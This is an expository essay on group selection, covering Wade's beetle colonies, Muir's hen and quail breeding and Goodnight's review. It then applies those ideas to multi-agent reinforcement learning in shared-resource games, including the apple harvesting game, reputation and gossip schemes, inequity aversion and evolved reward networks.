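In one treatment he took founders in groups of 16 from the largest colony until fewer than 16 beetles were left, then from the next largest, and so on. A colony of 200 beetles can found 12 new ones, so four colonies that size could supply the whole next round. In another treatment he started with the smallest colonies instead. In the main control every colony founded one successor, so only selection within colonies could change the beetles. In another control he picked the parent colonies at random.

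The treatments diverged within three or four rounds. After nine rounds, colonies averaged 178 adults in the line selected for large colonies and 20 in the line selected for small ones, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. The main control had fallen from more than 200 adults per colony to about 50, so selection for large colonies had mostly prevented a decline.

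Wade attributed the decline in the control to selection within colonies. A beetle that eats other beetles' eggs gets a meal and removes competitors of its young, so cannibalism can spread through a colony even though it shrinks the colony. Inbreeding may have contributed too, since only 16 beetles founded each colony in every round. But the large line had the same number of founders and shrank much less.

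### Many ways to have few adults

Wade then tested the beetles to find out what had changed. Differences in fecundity, development time, body weight and cannibalism each explained part of the divergence in colony size. Some of these differences have little to do with restraint. For example, a larva that grows too slowly to be an adult on day 37 lowers the count without giving up anything for its neighbours.

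The beetles got fresh flour every round, so no colony suffered later for overusing it. Wade selected for the number of adults on one day, so any inherited trait that changed this number could spread. A breeder who wants restraint has to select for a result that only restraint can produce, which is difficult when cannibalism or slow growth gives the same count.

*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses Wade's beetle experiment to warn against wishful thinking. In its account, Wade selected for low numbers, and "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae," rather than restrain their breeding. Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, argued that the early group selectionists had started from an outcome they found beautiful and looked for a reason nature would produce it. In his view, if they had asked what selection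 for small populations would favour, they should have thought of cannibalism long before restraint.

The warning is sound, but Yudkowsky's retelling leaves out much of the experiment. Wade's summary lists cannibalism as only one of the traits involved and does not single out female larvae. It also lists fecundity, so some of the beetles in the small line probably did lay fewer eggs. Yudkowsky doesn't mention the control either, where colonies lost about three quarters of their adults although nobody was selecting for small colonies. Competition within colonies could therefore produce much of the shrinkage by itself.

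The essay also omits the large line, where selection between colonies opposed the decline and probably limited cannibalism. Whether group selection favoured eating other beetles' young depended on which colonies Wade bred from.

A lecture by Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, makes the opposite error. It says Wade selected for "self-limiting behaviors" by breeding from the densest colonies. Beetles in those colonies may have eaten fewer of one another's eggs, but they were not limiting their numbers.

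### Hens chosen by the cage

Hens kept together in cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who picks the best individual layers can make the pecking worse, because a hen may lay well partly by harming her cage-mates. In 1982 William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began breeding from whole cages of hens instead.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, put each sire family, a group of hens with the same father, in a cage of its own and then kept or rejected the whole family. The cages held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. The results changed greatly in a few generations:

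| Measure over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. At the earlier laying rate, a hen that lived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs, so longer life alone accounts for roughly 90 of the 146 additional eggs. The rest came from faster laying, and neither change required a hen to lay fewer eggs than she could.

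Muir also kept an unselected control line in single-bird cages, where 9.1% of the hens died in the sixth generation. The selected hens therefore survived about as well in shared cages as the control hens did alone. Because the control hens lived alone, we can't tell from them how much deaths in shared cages would have fallen without selection, for example because of better care. Better care is unlikely to explain most of a fall this large, though. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), a companion paper on behaviour, compared the selected line, the unselected control and a commercial strain under the same conditions, in both single-bird and 12-bird cages, all with intact beaks.

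Popular accounts usually describe a different comparison. ProSocial World (2016), for example, says that Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage. The abstracts of the two 1996 papers do not mention a line bred this way. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) later wrote, in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, that individual selection from the same base population had failed and made survival worse. They describe group-selected hens with nearly perfect plumage and few or no deaths, and individually selected hens that laid less, pulled out one another's feathers and killed more cage-mates. The paper gives no death rates or egg counts for the individually selected birds, so the direction of the difference is much better supported than its size.

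It is also unclear whether the peaceful hens were restrained. If a hen gains food or space by pecking, she gives something up by stopping. But Ian Duncan, a researcher at the University of Guelph, described pecking as "a feeding mechanism gone wrong" in The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s*. If he is right, a hen loses nothing by leaving her cage-mates alone, and selection between cages just removed a harmful habit.

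### Why whole groups can respond so strongly

Selection between groups can have a lasting effect only if the differences between groups are inherited. The genes of a beetle or hen can affect how well its companions do, as well as how well it does itself. Geneticists call the effects on companions indirect genetic effects.

Japanese quail fight and sometimes kill one another. Muir and colleagues measured how a quail's genes affect its own weight and the weight of its cage-mates. They kept 16 birds to a cage and recorded each bird's weight at 43 days, counting a dead bird as zero. The variance in weight due to a bird's own genes was D = 24.6. The variance in its genetic effect on each cage-mate was S = 1.04. The covariance between the two effects was C = −1.2, so genes that made a bird heavier tended to make its cage-mates lighter.

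If a breeder picks the heaviest individuals from cages of n unrelated birds, the change in average weight is proportional to

D + (n − 1)·C = 24.6 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6

The first term is the gain from the birds' own genes, and the second is what they take from one another. About three quarters of the gain disappears. A breeder who picks whole cages can use everything that a bird's genes do to the cage, and the variance in this total effect is

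D + 2(n − 1)·C + (n − 1)²·S = 24.6 − 36 + 234 ≈ 223

The total variance in weight among unrelated birds is only about 165, including a residual of 124.5. The heritable variation available to selection can therefore exceed all the variation a breeder sees among individuals, because each bird's small effects on its 15 cage-mates add up. Muir and colleagues think this is why the hens at first improved more than the superiority of the chosen parents would ordinarily allow.

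An experiment tested the theory by breeding quail for weight in two kinds of cage. In one line, birds with the same father shared a cage. In the other, no two birds in a cage had the same father. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of breeding in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. In the later rounds, 6.6% of the birds in the family cages died, compared with 8.5% in the mixed ones.

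The tenfold difference doesn't isolate the effect of kinship. The researchers ranked birds with a statistical method that also used information about their relatives. This gave each bird some credit for its cage-mates' performance in family cages but not in mixed ones. Family cages therefore combined closer relatedness with more selection on groups, and both should have helped.

Mixing between groups also matters. Goodnight (2005) notes in *Multilevel selection* that early models usually pooled the members of successful groups and redistributed them at random, which removes many of the differences between groups. Wade founded each new colony from a single parent colony, so differences could build up over successive rounds. In the control with randomly chosen parent colonies, chance alone shifted much of the variation in colony size from within lines of descent to between them.

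Some heritable differences between groups cannot be found in any single animal. Goodnight bred communities of two flour beetle species, selecting them for the population size or emigration rate of one species. The selected communities diverged, but the differences vanished when he separated the species. When he then paired each selected species with an unselected strain of the other, the differences in emigration returned but those in population size did not. The differences in population size evidently depended on inheriting a particular combination of the two strains, which selection on individual beetles could not have favoured directly.

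Goodnight's review lists twelve laboratory studies, including Wade's and Muir's, and all found a significant response to group selection. That consistency is impressive, even though failed experiments may be less likely to be published. In one of Goodnight's own experiments, on the leaf area of small cress plants, the plants responded to selection between groups but not to selection of individuals.

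### Kinship, and groups that nobody selects

*Productive chickens* (2013), a blog post, objects that supporters of group selection cite the hens without mentioning that the cages held close relatives. It adds that the breeders thought of the method as kin selection. The post is right about the history. It quotes the breeders as saying that Craig had "advocated kin selection" in 1982, with families caged together and judged by their average performance. Craig and Muir also describe the selected line as bred on the group performance of kin.

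The result still holds despite this objection, because selection between groups depends on how much the cages differ, whatever the cause. But the objection limits what the hen experiment can show about groups of unrelated animals.

The beetles seem to be a better test, because Wade formed the first colonies at random. But every later colony descended from one parent colony, so its members became related. Sixteen beetles carry 32 copies of each gene. If all the founders breed equally, the share of the original genetic variation that lies between colonies in the control lines after nine rounds is about

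1 − (1 − 1/32)⁹ ≈ 0.25

Goodnight replies more broadly that groups can also differ because of shared infections, learned customs, enforcement of common behaviour or a food supply that members have depleted. These differences can strengthen selection between groups of non-relatives, but they produce lasting change only if new groups inherit them.

The harder objection is that this kind of selection may be rare in nature. An experimenter can discard most groups every generation and keep migrants out, whereas wild groups usually exchange migrants and, as a University of Utah lecture points out, often last for many generations. Yudkowsky describes a simulation in which altruists give up 3% of their fitness, groups of altruists are twice as fit as selfish ones, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the dead. Altruists persist alongside selfish individuals in groups of 25, but selfishness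 takes over completely if groups have 50 members or altruists give up 6% of their fitness.

Muir and colleagues reply that selection need not act only on whole groups. They calculate that, in quail, giving group performance 20% of the weight in selection achieves nearly as much as selecting entire groups, provided that the members of each group are at least half-siblings. With unrelated birds, the same weight achieves more than half as much, and a weight of about 80% is needed to come close to the full effect. They conclude that suitable conditions may be common in nature. Their calculation shows that a small amount of selection on groups may be enough in one population of quail, but it doesn't measure how often wild groups experience even that much.

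Field studies have looked for group selection directly. Goodnight describes one on jewelweed, a wild plant, in which he and his colleagues treated all neighbours within 25 centimetres as part of a plant's group. Larger plants produced more closed, self-pollinating flowers, but plants with larger neighbours produced fewer. The two effects were about equal, so a patch of large plants did no better than a patch of small ones. Under contextual analysis this is group selection, although the Price equation would show almost none between patches. In 2005 Goodnight wrote that nobody had yet tested experimentally whether such selection in nature leads to evolutionary change like that seen in the laboratory.

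## What independent reinforcement learners do to a shared resource

Wade and Muir made groups compete by choosing which ones would breed. Reinforcement learners that share a resource usually face no such competition. Each agent adjusts its own policy to its own rewards, and a group's success does not make its policies spread. Selection still happens among the actions open to each agent, and it follows nearly the same equation as natural selection.

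### Selection among an agent's own actions

Cross learning, one of the simplest learning rules, shows why. An agent chooses each action at random, according to a set of probabilities. After each action, it receives a reward r between 0 and 1, moves the probability of that action a fraction r of the way towards 1, and scales down the other probabilities so that they all still sum to 1.

Suppose an agent at the lake takes the double share with probability 0.1 and the single share otherwise, and that the rewards are 0.5 and 0.25. If it takes the double share, the probability of doing so again jumps to 0.55. If it takes the single share, that probability slips to 0.075. The average of these outcomes, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.1225, so the agent tends to become greedier. In general, the probability xₐ of action a changes on average by

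xₐ · (rₐ − r̄)

where rₐ is the reward for the action and r̄ is the agent's average reward. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a type spreads through a population in proportion to its advantage over the average. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved that Cross learning follows it when the steps are small, as Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, recount.

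Most learners also take later rewards into account. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar equation for actor-critic learning, in which one part of the agent estimates how good each action is and another adjusts the policy. The equation replaces the reward rₐ with the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect after taking the action. Geng and colleagues compare each agent, in each situation it can face, to a population whose members are actions. An added exploration term keeps rare actions in use, much as mutation keeps rare types in a population.

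The equation describes the average course of learning when policies change slowly and the agent has time to estimate values accurately. Even then, Barfuss and colleagues found that learning sometimes led to cycles or chaos instead of a stable outcome. When agents learn from small samples, chance also affects the outcome. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that smaller samples helped learners escape mutual defection in a game where mutual cooperation was also stable.

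Learning from one's own reward resembles selection within a group, because the effect of an action on other agents doesn't count. But selection within a group compares an agent with its neighbours, while a learner compares its own actions with one another. In the earlier example of restrained and greedy agents, a greedy agent always does better than a restrained partner, so selection within a pair favours greed. If offspring are treated as rewards, a learner with a restrained partner would still learn restraint, because turning greedy would lower its own reward. In a group of ten, turning greedy would raise its reward, so it would learn greed.

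Independent learners can therefore discover restraint that benefits them, which is really prudence, but they tend to unlearn restraint that leaves them worse off. Agents that copy whichever neighbour earned more would become greedy even in pairs.

### When the resource changes the payoffs

So far the rewards have been fixed, but harvesting changes the resource, and this changes what each action pays. In 2016 Joshua Weitz and four colleagues published a model of this feedback. Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, restate it as two coupled equations. Let x be the share of low consumers and n the level of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). Then

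dx/dt = x · (1 − x) · g(x, n)

dn/dt = n · (1 − n) · (θ·x − α·(1 − x))

The first line is the replicator equation for two actions, where g is how much more a low consumer earns than a high consumer. In the second line, low consumers let the resource recover at rate θ and high consumers run it down at rate α. The resource grows whenever the share of low consumers is above α/(α + θ). The factor n·(1 − n) makes this growth logistic and keeps its level between 0 and 1, as *Optimal control policies for evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback* (2018) explains.

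Four numbers determine g. When the resource is full, a high consumer earns more than a low one, by G_L if its partner is a low consumer and by G_H if its partner is a high consumer. When the resource is depleted, a low consumer earns more by E_L or E_H, either of which may be negative. In between, g is the weighted average

g = (1 − n)·[x·E_L + (1 − x)·E_H] − n·[x·G_L + (1 − x)·G_H]

Leaving aside borderline cases, there are three regimes:

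| Regime | Condition | What happens to the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | E_H > 0 and E_L lies between −(θ/α)·E_H and (G_L/G_H)·E_H | Settles at a level above zero |
| Cycles | E_H > 0 and E_L is above (G_L/G_H)·E_H | Swings between nearly full and nearly empty |
| Collapse | Any other case | Falls towards zero |

For example, let α = θ, so that the resource needs at least half of the users to be low consumers. Let G_L = G_H = 1 and E_H = 0.5. If E_L = 0, the resource settles at 20% of its full level. If E_L = −0.8, only about 38% of users remain low consumers even when the resource is nearly gone, so it collapses.

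If E_L = 1, low consumption brings more reward the more common it is, so the population keeps overshooting. High consumption spreads while the resource is plentiful. Once the resource is scarce, low consumption takes over and the resource recovers. This recovery depends on the resource never quite reaching zero in the model, and a fish stock driven that low might not come back.

Low consumers in the persistence regime are not restrained in the sense used here, because once the resource settles, both types get the same payoff and a low consumer would gain nothing by switching. The resource persists only if low consumption has the higher payoff when the resource is scarce, even for someone surrounded by high consumers. Vahmian and Paarporn think of these payoffs as an environmental policy, such as a subsidy for electric vehicles. Strengthening the policy raises the level at which the resource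 settles but doesn't change the final share of low consumers, which is always α/(α + θ).

Their extension adds M greedy populations that use the same resource. Low consumption never gives a higher payoff in these populations, so everyone in them ends up a high consumer. Each greedy population has a leader who sets its extraction rate, and the leader's payoff is that rate times the resource level. If the greedy populations' total extraction rate exceeds θ, the resource collapses. Below θ, the resource can survive if more of the responsible population become low consumers. With α = θ = 1 and a total greedy rate of 0.5, the share of low consumers in the responsible population has to rise from 50% to 75%.

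Vahmian and Paarporn then asked what the leaders would choose if each made the best response to the others. Among choices that keep the resource alive, they found exactly one equilibrium in which all the leaders choose the same rate. When E_L is positive, the resource survives any number of greedy populations, and its level approaches E_L/(E_L + G_L) as more are added. This is about 28% in one of their examples, where E_L = 0.8 and G_L = 2.1. When E_L is zero or negative, the level falls towards zero as greedy populations are added. Each leader's payoff shrinks towards zero in both cases.

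Without the restriction to choices that keep the resource alive, there are infinitely many other equilibria in which the resource is destroyed. If each leader's rivals already extract more than θ in total, no leader can save the resource by cutting back alone.

### What patience can and cannot do

Agents in these equations respond only to current payoffs. A learner with a high discount factor also weighs how its harvest affects later rewards, which can make holding back worthwhile. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* gives exact conditions for this in a small game. Two agents repeatedly choose whether to help each other at a cost c. Help is worth b_A to the partner when the environment is productive and a smaller amount, b_B, when it is degraded. The environment is productive on the next step if both help and degraded otherwise.

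An agent that withholds help once saves c now and loses b_A − b_B on the next step. Helping in both conditions is therefore stable when

γ · (b_A − b_B) > c

With b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, the agent does better by helping if its discount factor is above one third. Patience can make helping worthwhile only if the agent would lose more later by not helping than it saves now. If b_A were only 2.5, the agent would save 1 now and lose 0.5 later, so it would do better not to help, however patient it was.

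Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, found a similar limit in a model of collective action under the risk of collapse. They used a learning equation close to the replicator equation, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020). If the collapse is severe and distant enough, caring more about the future can turn a tragedy of the commons into a coordination problem, where cooperating is the better choice if others cooperate too. It can even produce what they call a comedy of the commons, where cooperating is the better choice whatever the others do. Under other conditions, even strong concern for the future doesn't prevent the tragedy. With many actors, the outcome depends on how much damage a collapse does per actor.

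Patience also has less effect in larger groups. Geng and colleagues analysed a game in which k agents can each pay c into a pool. The pool is multiplied by r_A in the productive state or r_B in the degraded one and then shared equally. Each defector adds 1/k to the chance that a productive environment degrades, and it recovers only if everyone contributes. An agent that defects in the productive state saves c, loses its own share c·r_A/k of what it would have put in, and has a 1/k chance of causing a loss of c·(r_A − r_B) on the next step. Contributing is the better choice when

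k < r_A + γ · (r_A − r_B)

Agents must also be patient enough to contribute in the degraded state, which is guaranteed when γ·(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, where γ is the discount factor. With the simulated values of r_A = 2.8 and r_B = 1.2, a discount factor of 0.63 supports cooperation in groups of three, and one of almost 1 supports it in groups of four. No discount factor can support it in groups of five. In the simulations, which used a discount factor of 0.999, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

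Even when patience makes cooperation stable, learners may not learn to cooperate. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, two agents enter a barren state whenever either defects, and they leave it with a probability of only 5% per step. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation and defection were both stable, and with weak exploration about half of all starting policies led to each. Moderate exploration eliminated the defecting outcome, so every starting policy led to cooperation, but too much exploration undermined cooperation as well.

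Restraint can also break down as a game nears its end. *Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems* describes simulations in which placing more value on the future slowed resource users' overuse and sometimes reversed it. But as the end approached, the users had less future to protect, and the resource eventually collapsed.

Agents in these models can usually see the state of the resource. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, found cases where agents that saw less learned better outcomes and even overcame social dilemmas. These results often required agents to explore more and give less weight to the future. The effect varied with the environment, so limited sight is not a general reason to expect restraint.

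### The apple game

In 2017 Perolat and colleagues built a game that was much harder to analyse with equations, to see what learners would do in it. Twelve agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. An agent sees only a window extending 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps.

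An apple can grow back only if there are others nearby. At each step, the chance depends on how many apples lie within two squares of the empty spot:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing nearby changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

An agent that picks from a dense patch does little harm, since the apple soon grows back. Reducing the number of nearby apples from five to two makes the patch regrow ten times more slowly, and picking the last apple leaves the patch bare until the game resets after about 1,000 steps. An agent that spares the last apple protects the patch only if no one else picks it.

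Each agent learned by deep Q-learning, then a standard method. A small neural network estimated the discounted sum of rewards that would follow each possible action. The agent either took the action with the highest estimate or acted at random, and the share of random actions fell gradually from 100% to 10%. The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. Agents at the start of a game therefore had almost no incentive to prevent a collapse halfway through it.

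An agent's own score says little about the state of the group, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

| Measure | Definition | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | All rewards collected by all agents, divided by the number of steps | Higher when the group collects more apples |
| Sustainability | The average time at which agents collect rewards | About 500 for steady picking over 1,000 steps, at most 250 if the apples run out at step 250 |
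| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality | 1 if all agents collect the same, 1/12 if one of twelve collects everything |
| Peace | The average number of agents in play | 12 if nobody hits anyone with the beam |

### From plenty to ruin and back

In the first of three training phases, which lasted about 900 games, the agents were poor harvesters and the apples stayed plentiful. They wandered at random, then learned to head for places with more apples. The beam brought them no benefit, so they learned to stop using it. Efficiency was close to its highest level in all of training, although the agents had not learned to manage the supply of apples.

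Around game 900, the agents each became good enough at picking apples that together they destroyed their supply. At the worst point, the apples were gone about 500 steps into each game, and the agents collected less than half as many as they had when acting at random. Apples had been plentiful in earlier games because the agents were bad at picking them, not because they were showing restraint.

From about game 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels. Apples now lasted through the whole game. Peace fell over the same period because the agents had learned to use the beam. When apples were scarce, hitting a rival let an agent collect apples that the rival would have taken. The agents first did this only when apples were very scarce, but later learned to do it when apples were more plentiful.

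The beam saved the apples by reducing the number of pickers. If each agent spent half its time out of play, only six of the twelve would be picking at any moment. In a version of the game without the beam, agents did not learn to harvest sustainably even with more training. Their sustainability ended up considerably lower, and they often exhausted the apples before the game was over. This comparison is the best evidence about the cause of the recovery, because the agents in both versions had the same learning method and the same incentive to preserve apples.

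### Guarding a territory

Perolat and colleagues also ran the game with the beam available to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to occupy a small part of the map and fire at others that came near. It kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory and collected more than any of the others typically did. The other eleven roamed the rest of the map and stripped it of apples.

When every agent had a beam, walls made it easier to exclude others. Rewards were more unequal on maps divided into regions with a single entrance than on maps with several entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn how to defend a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. Others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region was richer.

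None of this counts as restraint. An agent that defends a territory is prudent, like a sole owner, because it will later get most of the apples it spares. The agents it keeps out take less because the beam stops them. Territories limit use here, as Wynne-Edwards thought they did among grouse, but by force and for the holder's benefit.

The main game, where all twelve agents had beams, is slightly less clear. Agents may have picked more slowly as well as fighting more, and Perolat and colleagues didn't test this separately. They could have added one fast picker to a group of trained agents and checked whether it did better than the rest. Their own explanation, that fighting reduced the number of active pickers, still accounts for the recovery without any restraint, and the version without the beam supports it.

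The beam created a new dilemma. To study it, the researchers combined agents whose policies used the beam with agents whose policies did not, and varied the numbers of each. Late in training, agents that used the beam earned more than those that didn't in every mix, so each agent had a reason to use it. But the group earned most when seven agents did not use it. Up to a point, an agent that stopped using the beam would have earned less while the group earned more. The agents did not learn this kind of restraint either.

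### Adding reputation

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) tried to replace force with reputation in a version of the apple game called Harvest, with ten deep Q-learners and a smaller field of view. Without reputation, the average agent's harvest rose to about 67 apples a game and then fell to around 50 as the agents learned to deplete the patches. Sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260.

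This matches the first two phases that Perolat and colleagues saw, but Wu and Silva report no recovery. Their agents also had a time-out beam, and they trained for more than 5,000 games, far longer than the earlier agents needed to begin recovering. The studies differ in the number of agents, the field of view and other details, so it is hard to say why the results differ. But a beam evidently doesn't guarantee that learners will return to a sustainable harvest.

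In the other runs, agents rated one another by fixed rules. An agent that picked one of the last two apples in an observer's view got a bad mark, and one that stood beside such an apple without picking it got a good mark. If an observer saw no apples, everyone in its view got a bad mark. Firing the beam at an agent with a neutral or good reputation also earned a bad mark, but firing at one with a bad reputation did not, so agents could use the beam as a punishment. Researchers have also tried punishment among language-model agents.

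Each observer combined new marks with its previous opinion, then gossiped by replacing its opinion of each agent with the average opinion of everyone within a certain distance. Wu and Silva tried distances of zero (which kept opinions private), five squares, and the whole map. An agent's reputation, the average of the population's recent opinions of it, ranged from −1 to 1 and was added to its reward at every step.

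With reputation, average harvests rose above 110 apples at all three distances, more than twice the final level without it, and agents used the beam less. Sustainability improved as gossip reached farther, and it varied a lot between runs when opinions were private. Gossip across the whole map produced the largest harvests but the least equality. Wu and Silva suggest that agents everywhere could then recognise one with a bad reputation, so they kept removing it from play before it could improve its standing. Local gossip preserved most of the gain in sustainability without losing equality.

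The agents now left apples that they could have picked, which looks much more like restraint than anything in the earlier game. But they were now rewarded for their reputation as well as their harvest. A perfect reputation added as much reward at every step as picking an apple, and agents picked apples on only a small fraction of steps. If the games lasted about 1,000 steps, as the sustainability scores suggest, a steady reputation of 0.2 would add more to an agent's reward than all its apples. An agent that spared the last apple may have sacrificed some of its harvest, but it was probably doing what brought it the most total reward.

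Wu and Silva's agents had to discover how to act, but one rule rewarded them for leaving the last apples alone. The rules therefore came close to prescribing the cooperative strategies, although Wu and Silva write that nobody prescribed them. The agents also reported their opinions truthfully. Wu and Silva acknowledge that agents might spread false opinions about competitors or hide bad news about themselves, but they did not test this.

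Reputation can also work without an addition to the reward, if other agents act on it. In one of the games in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, an agent gets a bad reputation by refusing to help someone in good standing, and other agents refuse to help it if they notice. Refusing saves the agent c now, but on the next step its partner notices the bad reputation with probability q and withholds help worth b. Helping agents in good standing is therefore stable when γ·q·b > c, where γ is the discount factor. With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.9, γ must be above about 0.22. The agents in that simulation had no choice about refusing those with bad reputations, so the result doesn't show that learners would enforce the rule themselves.

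In all these cases, independent learners hold back when a territory, a partner who may refuse to help, or a bonus for good behaviour makes restraint more rewarding. Wu and Silva chose their bonus by hand, but a designer can let such additions to the reward evolve.

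## Selecting learners' motives by the success of their group

A designer who adds reputation to an agent's reward must decide how much weight to give it. Wang and colleagues started from a motive designed by hand and built a two-loop system that leaves such decisions to evolution. Its networks are tiny by current standards, but few later projects have applied multilevel selection to deep reinforcement learning as directly.

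### Envy and guilt

Some of the same researchers had already given learners a dislike of unequal outcomes, an idea from behavioural economics. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced each agent's reward r with

u = r − α·A − β·B

Here A is how far the other players are ahead of the agent in recent rewards, averaged over all of them, with those who are behind counting as zero. B is how far the agent is ahead of the others, averaged in the same way. The researchers loosely call the penalty for A envy and the penalty for B guilt.

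They tested these motives in two games with five players. Harvest is a version of the apple game. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river that is away from the field, and cleaning earns nothing. In both games, a player can give up 1 point to make another player lose 50.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. When all five players had it, two of them regularly cleaned the river. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly. Envy did nothing for Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious player could make harvesting sustainable by fining players who took too much. The other players had a selfish reason to hold back, since one fine cancelled the reward from 50 apples. However, the fines wasted a large part of the group's gains.

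Both motives worked by making the penalty for greed come much sooner. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward, it no longer helped.

Hughes and colleagues object to rewarding every learner for the group's total, though it might seem simpler, because a learner then gets credit for apples it had nothing to do with and can't easily tell which of its own actions helped. The problem gets worse as the group grows. They also expect such learners to fit their behaviour too closely to particular partners. They left open whether evolution could produce motives like envy and guilt.

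### A motive made of fourteen numbers

Wang and colleagues replaced the hand-made formula with a small neural network, which they called a reward network. It has five inputs, one for each player's recent rewards, with the agent's own always first. Each input is a running total that fades by 2.5% a step, so an apple eaten 27 steps ago counts about half as much as one eaten now. If f is the list of inputs, the extra reward is

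u = v₁·max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂·max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

where w₁ and w₂ each contain five weights. With b₁, b₂, v₁ and v₂, that makes fourteen numbers for evolution to adjust. A separate, larger policy network chooses the agent's actions and learns from u plus the ordinary reward.

The system kept a population of 50 agents and ran 500 games in parallel, each lasting 1,000 steps and using five agents drawn from the population. Copying began only after a settling-in period. Scores included only apples and fines, so a reward network couldn't improve its score just by producing larger rewards. Policy networks kept what they had learned when they were copied, whereas animals' offspring start afresh.

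Wang and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, each agent had its own reward network, played with random partners and was scored on its own return. The second kept individual networks but matched agents with partners of similar cooperativeness. The measure of cooperativeness in Cleanup was the time an agent had spent cleaning in its last game, and in Harvest it was how far the agent's return fell below the average.

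In the third design, all five players shared one randomly drawn reward network, which the system scored on the players' joint return. Each player still had its own policy network, scored on that player's individual return.

| Reward network | Partners | Result in Cleanup | Result in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Matched | Same as with random partners | Same as with random partners |
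| One per agent | Random | No better than without a network | Moderately better than without one |
| One per agent | Matched | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by all five | Random | As good as individual networks with matching | As good as individual networks with matching |

A group scores 400 in Harvest, or 80 apples each, if everyone picks as fast as possible. Shared networks did about as well as the hand-made motive in both games.

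Matching alone made no difference, probably because agents without a social motive all learn to stop cleaning, so matching has few lasting differences to act on. The measure of cooperation used in Harvest was also crude. It counted agents with low returns as cooperative, including clumsy pickers and agents that others had fined.

The evolved motives differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two v values ended up near zero. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that a simple motive, finding other players' rewards rewarding, was enough. In Harvest, both values were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to discourage others from overharvesting. This second interpretation is quite speculative, since nobody tested what each part of the network did.

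They also tried a version whose inputs were each player's expected future rewards. It generally did worse and was less stable, probably because agents first had to learn to predict their rewards. In Harvest, it also led to more fines than the shared network based on past rewards.

### Why sharing a motive works

Wang and colleagues were inspired by multilevel selection but did not use the Price equation to analyse their results. The equation may explain why sharing a reward network worked. Here each game is a group and the reward network is the inherited trait. If all five players have the same network, the trait doesn't vary within the group, so the within-group term is zero. Apart from random mutation, all change in the trait then comes from selection between groups.

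With individual networks and random partners, only about a fifth of the variation lies between groups of five. In the earlier example of restrained and greedy agents, restraint spreads if 2F > 0.5, where F is the share of variation between groups. Random groups give 2F = 0.4, so restraint declines. When the members of each group share a motive, all the variation lies between groups, so 2F = 2 and restraint spreads. The payoffs in Harvest and Cleanup are different, but sharing shifts selection in the same direction. Matching has a weaker effect because it only makes the members of each group more alike.

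This group selection is even stronger than breeding from whole cages of hens, because the five players share their entire motive, while hens from the same family share only some of their genes.

A selfish network therefore has no advantage. The system gives it to all five players, so they have no players with a more generous network to exploit, and they presumably do about as badly as agents with no social motive. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the evolved motives would survive among selfish players.

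Selection within groups still acts on the policy networks, because the system copies those that score higher individually, so a policy that takes more apples than its partners could spread. But each copy keeps learning from a reward that includes the shared motive, which probably counteracts the tendency to take more. Wang and colleagues didn't test the two effects separately.

As with the reputation bonus, a player that leaves an apple for the others may harvest less and still get the most total reward. But it gives up apples, which the outer loop counts.

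### If a selfish motive could enter

Suppose a group of five players with a generous motive collects 1,000 apples, 200 per player. If one player then receives a selfish network, that player collects 280 and the other four collect 160 each, so the group's total falls to 920.

If the system scores each network on its own player's harvest, the selfish network spreads because it gets 280, compared with 200 for a network in a fully generous group. If the system scores each network on the joint harvest, the selfish network gets 920 instead of 1,000, so it declines. Its four partners also get 920, so it gains no advantage over them.

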